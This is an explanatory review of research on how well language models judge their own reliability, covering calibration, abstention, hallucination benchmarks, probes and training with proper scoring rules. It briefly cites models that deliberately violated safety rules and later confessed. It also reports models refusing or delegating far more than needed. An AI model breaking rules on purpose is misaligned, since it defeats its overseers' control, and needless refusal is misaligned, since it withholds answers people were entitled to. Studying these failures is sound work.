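The most extreme result comes from mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, each of which it assigned at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its stated probability of success averaged 61.7%, but it succeeded on 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas stating 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. A model that picks the problems it rates most promising will tend to pick those it overrates, so the gap might be smaller on conjectures chosen by a mathematician. But an agent that selects its own work would have the same bias.

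OpenAI's GPT-6 models are still overconfident in the tests published so far. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) had GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna judge whether texts contained hallucinations, and their confidence exceeded their accuracy by 16 and 18 points. The same tests covered several "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing it out. Among those, the dataset accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence and the model for 15%.

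*Jev in Medicine* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence for 93% of its answers on one set of medical questions, including 180 of its 237 errors. Jev, a decision model, stated confidence that high for only 48 of its 346 errors. Yet when each model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, both were right about 94% of the time. GPT-6 Sol's figures therefore ranked its answers well, but the differences that mattered were between figures near the top of the scale. A harness with a record of past results could set a threshold in that range, but a patient would have no reason to know that the difference between 92% and 98% mattered.

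*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared Jev, a specialised model that outputs probabilities directly, with the stated confidence of nineteen language models. The researchers had predicted that Jev would be better calibrated than all of them. It was better calibrated than sixteen, but Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 had a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.066 to 0.075, against Jev's 0.157. Stated confidence can therefore be better calibrated than a specialised model's direct output. However, in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), confidence read from a forecasting model's activations had about half the ECE of the confidence the model stated.

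### Games that reward knowing one's limits

When a model states its confidence as a number, it might be imitating how people talk about being sure. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore tested seventeen models without asking for their confidence, an approach borrowed from experiments in which animals can skip trials they find uncertain.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, the model first receives a teammate's results on similar questions. It then answers each new question or passes it to the teammate, with the goal of getting the team as many correct answers as possible. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions, so he could check whether it passed the teammate the ones it had got wrong. A model might do this just by using signs that a question is hard, so he controlled for cues such as the question's length, topic and difficulty for humans.

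Many models still showed some knowledge of their own limits, and newer ones generally showed more, but the effect was weak. After the controls, the correlation between a model's choices and its earlier results never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. Where Ackerman could measure a model's uncertainty from its token probabilities, the correlation between that uncertainty and the model's choices reached almost 0.5 in the best case. Models also followed misleading cues. Several passed on factual questions with numerical answers more often than on other questions, although they were better than average at answering them.

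Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the only model whose choices about when to delegate ever made the team more accurate than sending every question to the better player would have. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models were too reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had a perfect record, which is a fault in their threshold for delegating and not necessarily in their underlying confidence.

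Ackerman first thought that models could judge their limits better on reasoning questions than on factual ones. In an interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, eight of eleven models improved their accuracy by delegating on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science problems, while only two did so on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers. The result was surprising because people seem to recognize at once whether they know a fact, but often have to start on a problem to see whether they can solve it.

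The two question sets differed in format as well as subject, so he wrote a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded once they could see the options, and many did worse on the science problems without them. Format therefore explained much of the apparent difference between factual and reasoning questions. Poor thresholds for delegating also contributed. GPT-4o answered too many of the factual questions itself, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too many. The later paper measured how well models' choices tracked their knowledge, instead of how much accuracy improved, and found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions (P = 0.32).

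Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. He told each model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. A model that could predict its earlier answer would always switch. The best models changed their answers about half as often as they should have, after allowing for changes that a neutral prompt also produced. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers on both question sets in a way that Ackerman couldn't explain by some other strategy. The ability to predict an answer seems to be separate from the ability to tell whether one can answer the question.

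### Long tasks and real conversations

Question-and-answer tests clearly show that a model's confidence usually carries some information about single answers, but they are a poor guide to how far off its confidence will be on a long task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) recorded agents' confidence with each tool call. Halfway through, agents stated an average confidence of 77% on tasks where they succeeded 31% of the time. This 46-point gap is about five times the one Michael and colleagues found on questions. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65%, which was still far too high. To know how far to trust an agent's stated confidence, an engineer would have to test the agent on her own kind of task.

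Real conversations differ from the tests in other ways. A person may never ask for a number, and nobody has marked her question as easy or hard. She also often gets a long reply that mixes right and wrong claims, and she could not tell from one overall confidence figure which to check. Sánchez had this problem while using Claude Fable 5 to help prepare his paper. The model presented accurate tables of his results alongside three false statements about the paper's design, in much the same tone. He noticed that the statements conflicted with what he knew of the experiment and checked the source documents. This was a single incident, but a reader who had not designed the experiment would have had little basis for spotting the errors.

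## Tests of when models decline to answer

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. A refusal is easier to act on than a confidence figure because neither a patient nor a harness has to decide whether 85% is high enough. But the model then has to decide when it is confident enough to answer, and most tests score a refusal no better than a wrong answer.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) blame hallucinations on the way developers grade models. Their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, is the journal version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

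Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess has some chance of being right, so on average it scores higher than declining to answer. For example, a model asked for a stranger's birthday would be right about once in 365 tries if it named a random date, so it should guess. In the threshold rule, the penalty L and the threshold are both zero for these tests.

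On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and hardly ever declined to answer. The newer GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, even though it made nearly four times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench's grading scale may rank "I don't know" below a passable answer with factual errors. Developers choose between versions of a model partly on such scores, so a technique that replaces errors with refusals can appear to make the model worse.

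More knowledge won't remove the problem, because some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that a model's error rate on such facts after its initial training will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should invent at least about a fifth of birthdays. Later training can teach it to decline instead, but a test that counts only right answers penalises developers who do this.

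### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing errors is an old way to discourage guessing on tests. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, a practice they call an open rubric. The confidence a model needs before answering depends on the size of that penalty. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but they don't include the size of the differences, so a model can't use the ranking alone to work out when to decline.

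An open rubric can instead reward abstaining. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and an abstention scores the threshold t, which is 0.75 when L is 3. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for a wrong answer, so this version creates the same incentives as the one that penalizes errors.

The researchers tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered first on its own and then with a simple check, in which it wrote two independent answers and judged whether they agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it answered "I don't know". The researchers ran this once without mentioning the scoring and then with rewards equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Abstaining has no benefit when the penalty is 0, so in that case the model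 picked the better of its two answers instead.

In this table, the first figure in each cell is the model alone and the second is the model with the check.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Score, penalty of 0 stated | Score, penalty of 1 stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
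| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who saw only the first column would reject the check because it lowers every model's accuracy. When the scoring was stated, the check helped every model at every penalty. The gain at a penalty of zero is less impressive than it looks because the check served a different purpose there.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right. The models generally declined more often as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough.

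Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, but the experiment can't distinguish overconfidence from a failure to apply the rule. Such a failure is possible because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models acted at very different thresholds even when they had an estimate of how accurate a prediction was likely to be. The experiment does show that tests with open rubrics would favour a technique that already reduces errors, but not that models trained under such rubrics would make fewer errors.

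The paper also concedes that people rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a question. An engineer can write the penalty for a wrong answer into an agent's instructions once, but the woman with the painkiller is unlikely to tell the model how much worse a wrong answer would be than no answer.

### What refusals cost in right answers

OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Yona and colleagues think that models that do this may withhold too many right answers along with the wrong ones. They argue that models have become more factual mostly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. They conjecture that models may never separate the two perfectly.

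Published AUROC figures for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. One method that compares the meanings of repeated answers averaged 0.79 over thirty combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies. Several of these models are now old, so current ones may score higher.

To show what such figures mean in practice, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for right answers from a distribution weighted towards high values, and scores for wrong answers from a heavily overlapping one weighted towards low values. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was almost perfect, so that any remaining difficulty came from the overlap. The AUROC was 0.71. Finally, they raised the confidence threshold for answering step by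 step and counted the remaining right and wrong answers.

Out of every 100 questions, the simulated model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. When it declines enough questions to meet the target of wrong answers on only 5% of all questions, it also loses 52% of its right answers, which leaves 36. About 12% of the 41 answers it still gives are wrong.

Giving up 39 right answers to avoid 20 errors is worthwhile if an error does at least about twice as much harm as a right answer does good, which is surely true for questions about drug safety but not for a pub quiz. At an AUROC of 0.85, the model would still lose about 28% of its right answers for the same reduction in errors, and the loss would fall below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more.

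The SimpleQA experiment tests this with real models. The researchers also scored the answers from the first column of the table above with a penalty of 1 per wrong answer, so subtracting those scores from the accuracies gives the error rates. GPT-5's errors, for example, fell from 44% of questions to 14% with the check. The next table compares the four models with the simulation.

| Case | Errors removed | Right answers lost |
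|---|---|---|
| Simulation, AUROC 0.71 | 80% | 52% |
| Simulation's target at AUROC 0.85 | 80% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with the check | 68% | 14% |
| GPT-5 with the check | 68% | 14% |
| Grok 4 with the check | 68% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with the check | 33% | 8% |

In the 0.71 simulation, removing 68% of the errors would also remove well over a third of the right answers. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 lost less than half that share, so the simulation seems to overstate the loss for them, at least when they can compare two of their own answers. They still lost one right answer in seven, and around a third of their errors remained.

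How much better models can get at choosing when to decline depends on whether they contain a better signal of correctness than the ones researchers have used so far. Some researchers think they do, and that better probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) could find it. Yona and colleagues agree that the search is worthwhile but doubt that a single representation of truth covers the full range of obscure facts. They note that existing probes often fail on new kinds of question, and that models sometimes give false answers with high internal confidence. They also cite an experiment in which models learned to confess deliberate violations of safety rules, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. They interpret this to mean that a model can't report an error it doesn't represent internally. These findings don't rule out a better probe, but the existence of a better signal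 remains unproven.

### Prompts that reward abstention

Users and engineers cannot retrain a commercial model, but they can change the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt that asks the model for its confidence, states a score for each outcome, and lists five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." In the main version, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and "I don't know" scores 0.4. These points appear only in the prompt and are not used to update the model.

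Whenever a model declined to answer, the researchers then made it give its best guess, to check whether it was right to decline. Without special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions in PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of its answers were wrong. By declining, it avoided 64% of the errors it would have made, but it also withheld 19% of the correct answers it would have given.

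That is a clear improvement, but the model still answered too often. Under the prompt's scoring, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence. GPT-5 mini's results work out to about 34 points per hundred questions, while it would have scored 40 by declining every question. This is consistent with the negative scores on SimpleQA.

Telling a model to say "I don't know" when unsure gave erratic results. GPT-5 mini's coverage, the share of questions it answered, fell to 29%, and it lost more than half of its right answers. The small open model Llama 3 8B declined nearly every question. A better comparison is to ignore the model's own choice of when to decline and release only the answers with the highest stated confidence, up to the same coverage.

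Zong and colleagues score each method by the share of errors it withholds minus the share of right answers it withholds. On this measure, I-CALM beats the plain threshold by an average of 28.7% across three models, but the results vary widely. I-CALM scores 78% higher for Llama, 16% higher for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8% lower for GPT-5 mini. For GPT-5 mini, a harness that ranked answers by stated confidence would have done slightly better than the model did by deciding for itself when to answer.

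Removing parts of the prompt shows what each contributes. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. Without the principles, it answered 68% and got 42% of those wrong. When the prompt no longer asked for confidence, it answered only 25% and was worse at choosing which questions to decline. Perhaps stating high confidence makes the model more likely to use that confidence as a reason to answer.

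However, GPT-5 mini did not use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. It responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. Even when the prompt offered 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, the model answered about two-thirds of the questions it could get right. Engineers who write a penalty into a prompt should therefore check how often the model declines, because it may not apply the confidence threshold that the penalty implies.

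### Questions that have no answer

Somebody knows the answer to each of these questions. People also ask questions that nobody can answer, or that leave out something essential. For example, the woman with the painkiller might forget to say which blood-pressure tablets she takes. A good response in such cases may be to decline or to ask for more information.

AbstentionBench (Kirichenko et al., 2025) tests models on unanswerable questions. Its main result is that reasoning models fail on them. Yona and colleagues cite it as evidence that extended reasoning makes models worse at abstaining. They suggest that current training rewards models for reasoning until they reach an answer, so they end up justifying a wrong answer when they should have stopped.

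A reasoning model could estimate its chances of being right better than an ordinary chat model and still be less willing to decline. That may explain the apparent conflict with the LifeEval results, where reasoning models stated much better calibrated confidence than chat models. Yona and colleagues make a similar point, citing work in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better even though they hallucinated more. If that is right, refusal tests underestimate how well these models can assess their own limits. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer reasoning models may behave differently.

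### AA-Omniscience and the newest models

The best current figures come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test that penalises errors by default. Its creators used an automated question writer to produce 6,000 factual questions on 42 subjects in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers, as a percentage of all questions, so it runs from −100 to 100. Refusals score zero.

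When the company Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page later listed GPT-6 Astra first, with a score of 44 on the same 6,000 questions. In October 2026, the company removed the questions that had become too easy. This lowered most scores, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

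Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals).

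This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined, rather than among all the questions it answered. A model can therefore score well by refusing nearly everything. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the old version, 1%.

Published figures show that two leading models behave very differently. Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the questions right, and its score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% wrong. Its hallucination rate must then be near 70%, although only about a quarter of its answers are wrong. Carbon's score and hallucination rate imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable is the better model if errors carry no penalty, but with a penalty of 4 for each error, Carbon would score about 40 and Fable about −20.

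Carbon's result also bears on the conjecture that abstention must sacrifice many right answers. The test didn't force a guess after each refusal, as the I-CALM experiment did, so the number of right answers Carbon withheld is unknown. But if it could have got no more than Fable's 68% right by answering everything, it gave up at most 14% of its right answers while avoiding about 86% of its errors. That would be a much better trade-off than in the simulation, even at an AUROC of 0.85. The assumption could easily be wrong, since Carbon may be able to answer more questions correctly than Fable, but the result suggests that at least some models are getting better at identifying which questions they can answer correctly.

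### Hedged answers

Yona and colleagues propose that models give doubtful answers with a warning instead of refusing. They redefine a hallucination as an error that a model presents with confidence, so a wrong answer no longer counts as one if it comes with a warning that fits that particular answer.

They call this faithful uncertainty. They treat agreement among a model's repeated answers as its internal confidence, and a second model estimates from the wording alone how likely a reader would be to believe the answer. The closer the two figures are, the more faithful the wording. On a scale where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the confidence and 1 is perfect, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

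Faithful wording is easier to achieve than certainty about the facts, because the wording only has to reflect how consistent the model's own answers are. But if a model gives the same false answer every time, faithful wording will express full confidence in it. Yona and colleagues concede that only better knowledge can fix such errors.

Kalai and colleagues are less in favor of releasing doubtful answers. They note that a model could give a wrong answer every time, state 0% confidence in each, and have no calibration error. They think it may be better in many applications to withhold such answers, particularly from people who ignore warnings.

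Their disagreement matters mainly for advice. In the simulation, the model withholds 59 of every 100 answers, and 39 of those 59, about two-thirds, are right. If it gave all 59 with a warning instead, readers could use them as leads. The woman with the painkiller could take such an answer to her pharmacist, and someone settling a bet could just accept it. Hedged answers are less useful to people who would have to check every one, and they may harm people who never check.

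When a coding agent works without an engineer to read its warnings, hedging does not keep its correct answers from being lost. If the same figures applied to a hundred software faults, the harness would pass 59 to an engineer, who would spend time on 39 that the agent would have fixed correctly.

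## Confidence signals inside the model and training to report them

Stated confidence and refusals are both text the model writes. A harness can sometimes ignore that text and measure confidence from how the model produced the answer, using token probabilities, repeated samples or activations.

### Measuring confidence without asking

Token probabilities require almost no extra computation because the model already produces them when it generates an answer. Their main weakness is that they can be low when only the phrasing is uncertain. If a model splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", neither version gets a high probability even though both mean the same thing. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes this as conflating uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about phrasing.

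Semantic entropy measures only the uncertainty about meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, start by sampling ten answers to the same question. Another model then checks which answers imply each other, and those that do go into the same group. Finally, the researchers compute

semantic entropy = −Σ P(C) ln P(C),

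where P(C) is the total probability of the answers in group C. A simpler version uses the share of the ten answers in each group and works about as well. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. It is 0.61 if seven mean one thing and three another, and 2.30 if all ten differ. These values aren't probabilities of being right, so an engineer needs past results to convert them or to choose a threshold.

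When the researchers computed entropy without grouping answers by meaning, the average AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The grouping can make mistakes, however. In one case it treated a full date and the year alone as different answers, which made the model look unsure about when a television service had launched. A more serious limit is that a model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in all ten samples, so its entropy will be low. Faithful wording has the same limit.

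A linear probe learns to predict success from the model's activations. A researcher runs the model on questions with known answers, records the activations at one layer and one token position, and fits a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum predicts whether the answer is right. In a careful version of this method, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains a probe for every combination of layer and position, chooses the best one on questions held back from training, and tests it only once on new questions. Researchers can also train a probe to predict semantic entropy. *SEReDeEP* (2025) explains that this avoids the repeated sampling otherwise needed to estimate it.

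| Signal | Extra computation per answer | What it requires | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A few more words | Text | Anyone |
| Token probabilities | Almost none | Probabilities from the provider or an open model | Some harnesses |
| Semantic entropy, simpler version | About ten more answers, plus comparisons of meaning | Text | Any harness with the budget |
| Linear probe | Almost none | Activations, and past questions with known answers | The model's developer, or anyone running an open model |

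A chat user could ask the same question in ten new conversations and compare the replies, but few would. Kumaran notes that stated confidence is the only measure available for many widely used models.

### Internal signals compared with stated confidence

People who see only a model's stated confidence may miss a lot of information about whether its answers are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) compared several signals from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.55. First-token entropy had an AUROC of 0.70, and a probe scored between 0.62 and 0.84 depending on the layer and position. The paper also reports 0.999 for ten repeated samples, but that figure depends on how many of the samples match the answer key, which a harness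 would not have for a new question.

*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images. Its average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% under all nineteen test conditions, even when poor light reduced its accuracy to 22%. Internal confidence in the same predictions had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99, though each condition had only about a hundred items. Kumaran found the gap in larger models too. When he used token probabilities and stated confidence together to predict which answers were right, typically only about 2% of their combined explanatory power was unique to stated confidence.

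Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause of this gap in the activations of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B would get a question right in fifty attempts, using activations recorded without asking the model about its confidence. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence it would state. On new questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

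Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the two probes stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Two random directions in such a large space would also be nearly at right angles, so the accuracy and stated-confidence directions are about as unrelated as two random ones. Miao and Ungar then removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence. The accuracy probe kept 72% to 96% of its explanatory power, so most of the information about accuracy lies outside those ten directions.

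Using a different method of finding the directions, Miao and Ungar got a cosine similarity of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked it to both rate its confidence and solve the problem. They call this "reasoning contamination", which is slightly misleading because the prompt asked the model to give its rating before writing any reasoning.

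### Steering stated confidence towards the internal signal

Steering means adding a chosen set of numbers to a model's activations as it writes. To find these numbers, Miao and Ungar had the model rate its confidence on the same questions under eleven prompts, from one telling it to be extremely uncertain to one with no such instruction. For each question, they averaged the activations for ratings above 75% and subtracted the average for ratings below 25%, then averaged these differences over all the questions. Adding the result to the activations raises the model's stated confidence, and subtracting the result lowers it. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 86% with the strongest upward steering in one test, and 18% with the strongest downward steering.

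The calibration method first uses the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of solving a problem. The method then steers the model while the model rates its confidence, using the amount of steering that made it state that figure on average in earlier trials. The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering. On MATH, ECE fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

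These gains are large, but they come from knowing how hard a question is for the model. Miao and Ungar compared the average of fifty confidence ratings with the success rate over fifty attempts, and the probe reads the activations before the model starts to answer, so it cannot distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem. They tested calibration only on MATH. The steering numbers found on MATH shifted stated confidence on other subjects (only slightly for Qwen), but this doesn't show that the accuracy probe would work on those subjects.

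A harness or chat service with access to the probe can use the probe's estimate directly, without steering. Steering is mainly useful when the model itself has to express the confidence, for example within a longer explanation.

### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

A developer can also train the model to state better confidence in the first place, using a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a model gets the best expected score by stating its true probability of being right. The Brier score is one example. If the true probability is p and the model states q, its average penalty is

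p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. If the true probability is 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.40 for stating 100%. If the penalty were instead the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome, it would average 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

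Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the Brier penalty with the usual reward for a right answer:

reward = z − (q − z)²,

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that states its true probability earns p² on average, so it still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. A reward for calibration alone would have the problem that Kalai and colleagues point out, since deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence would score perfectly. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, has this problem even when combined with the reward for a right answer. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would average about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would score zero.

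*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same reward from the threshold rule. For a user with threshold t, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and declining scores 2t − 1. The model answers if its confidence q is at least t. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the score is 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the reward above. Training with the Brier score is therefore like training a model for users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

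Wu and colleagues had first tried putting the threshold in the prompt, much as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests, and training the small model Qwen3-4B with the matching penalty for errors. The model hardly adjusted its refusals to the threshold, and it refused to answer too often even when errors carried no penalty. This preliminary experiment suggests that stating the penalty during training may not be enough to teach a model to act on it.

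### What training improves and where it transfers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. They tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science. The table compares its stated confidence with signals from a model they trained only to answer correctly.

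| Source of confidence | AUROC, same task | ECE, same task | AUROC, new tasks | ECE, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate model trained to judge answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Stated, training with the Brier reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

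The Brier reward hardly affected accuracy on the original task (62.1%, against 63.0% with ordinary training), and it turned stated confidence from useless into a fairly good signal of whether an answer was right. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. On the original task, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, but they were far too high. The model had usually settled on an answer in its reasoning, so it gave that answer a probability near 1 when writing it, whether or not it was right.

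On new tasks, the trained model's stated confidence was the best signal in the table, but an ECE of 0.21 is still high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. The probe's weak result is also a reason not to assume that activations always contain an accessible signal. Cacioli's probe had an AUROC of 0.81 when it read the last layer, which Damani and colleagues also used, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the difference.

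Wu and colleagues tested transfer between less similar tasks. They trained Qwen3-4B only on mathematics and then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions to which it knows very few of the answers. They compared it with much larger models from 2025, which they prompted for confidence but did not train. The ECE here is a smoothed version that doesn't depend on how the evaluator groups the answers.

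| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-4B with the Brier reward | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

Wu and colleagues say the small model's calibration error is on a par with that of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but Grok's error is a third lower. The small model does match Gemini, but both are poorly calibrated. The small model's error of 0.459 implies that it stated roughly 50% confidence on average while getting 6% of answers right. If it had stated 6% every time, it would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.05 instead of 0.34.

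The rise in AUROC is better evidence of transfer, because reporting the same confidence for every answer could not produce it. Training on mathematics made the model better at identifying which of its few factual answers were right, although it had learned no new facts. On hard mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 after ordinary training and 0.71 for GPT-5, which solved far more of them.

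The same method can produce a confidence score for each step of a solution. Wu and colleagues had no correctness labels for individual steps during training, so they used the lowest step score as the confidence in the whole answer. This encourages the model to give low confidence to the step most likely to be wrong. AUROC for individual steps rose from 0.62 to 0.79. Step scores could help someone reading a long reply decide which parts to check.

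### A failed attempt and a likely cause

Cacioli tried to get the benefit of repeated sampling from a single reply. He had Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and turned the number of right answers into a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. He then trained the model to state that figure. Before collecting any evaluation data, he registered his method and the results that would lead him to stop.

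AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, the registered method had kept only questions where its most frequent answer was right. Nearly all the remaining confidence targets were therefore high, and the model had almost no examples of when to state low confidence.

Cacioli then restored the other questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. This result needs replication because he had not registered the second attempt. The model also learned to state almost only 5% or 95% confidence. It was right on 77% of the answers it gave 95% and 22% of those it gave 5%. Its accuracy was still 7.5 points below where it started. On exam questions outside the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

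Wang and colleagues attribute the limits of reinforcement learning to a similar shortage of low confidence figures. They show that a reward changes a model's use of a figure in proportion to how often the model already outputs it. A model that never outputs 30% therefore gets no reward for outputting it when it should. This may be why AUROC did not rise in their training run but did in that of Damani and colleagues, who started with a different model.

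Wang and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. The confidence target for each example is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that answer (1 or 0). They use equal numbers of examples for each target, and the model learns confidence from all of them but reasoning only from those with right answers. They report that this improves calibration and discrimination with five methods of reinforcement learning.

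### Whether the signal or its expression is missing

For single questions, much of the problem is how models express their confidence. Internal signals often separate right answers from wrong ones when stated confidence doesn't, and training can improve stated confidence without adding knowledge. But the internal signals are also imperfect, so Miao and Ungar's description of the problem as a readout failure, "not a knowledge deficit", is too strong as a general claim. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts earlier findings that probes trained to detect true statements failed on changes as simple as negation. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a probe trained on trivia transferred to other subjects better than predictors that saw only the text of the question, but it didn't transfer to a set of arithmetic word problems.

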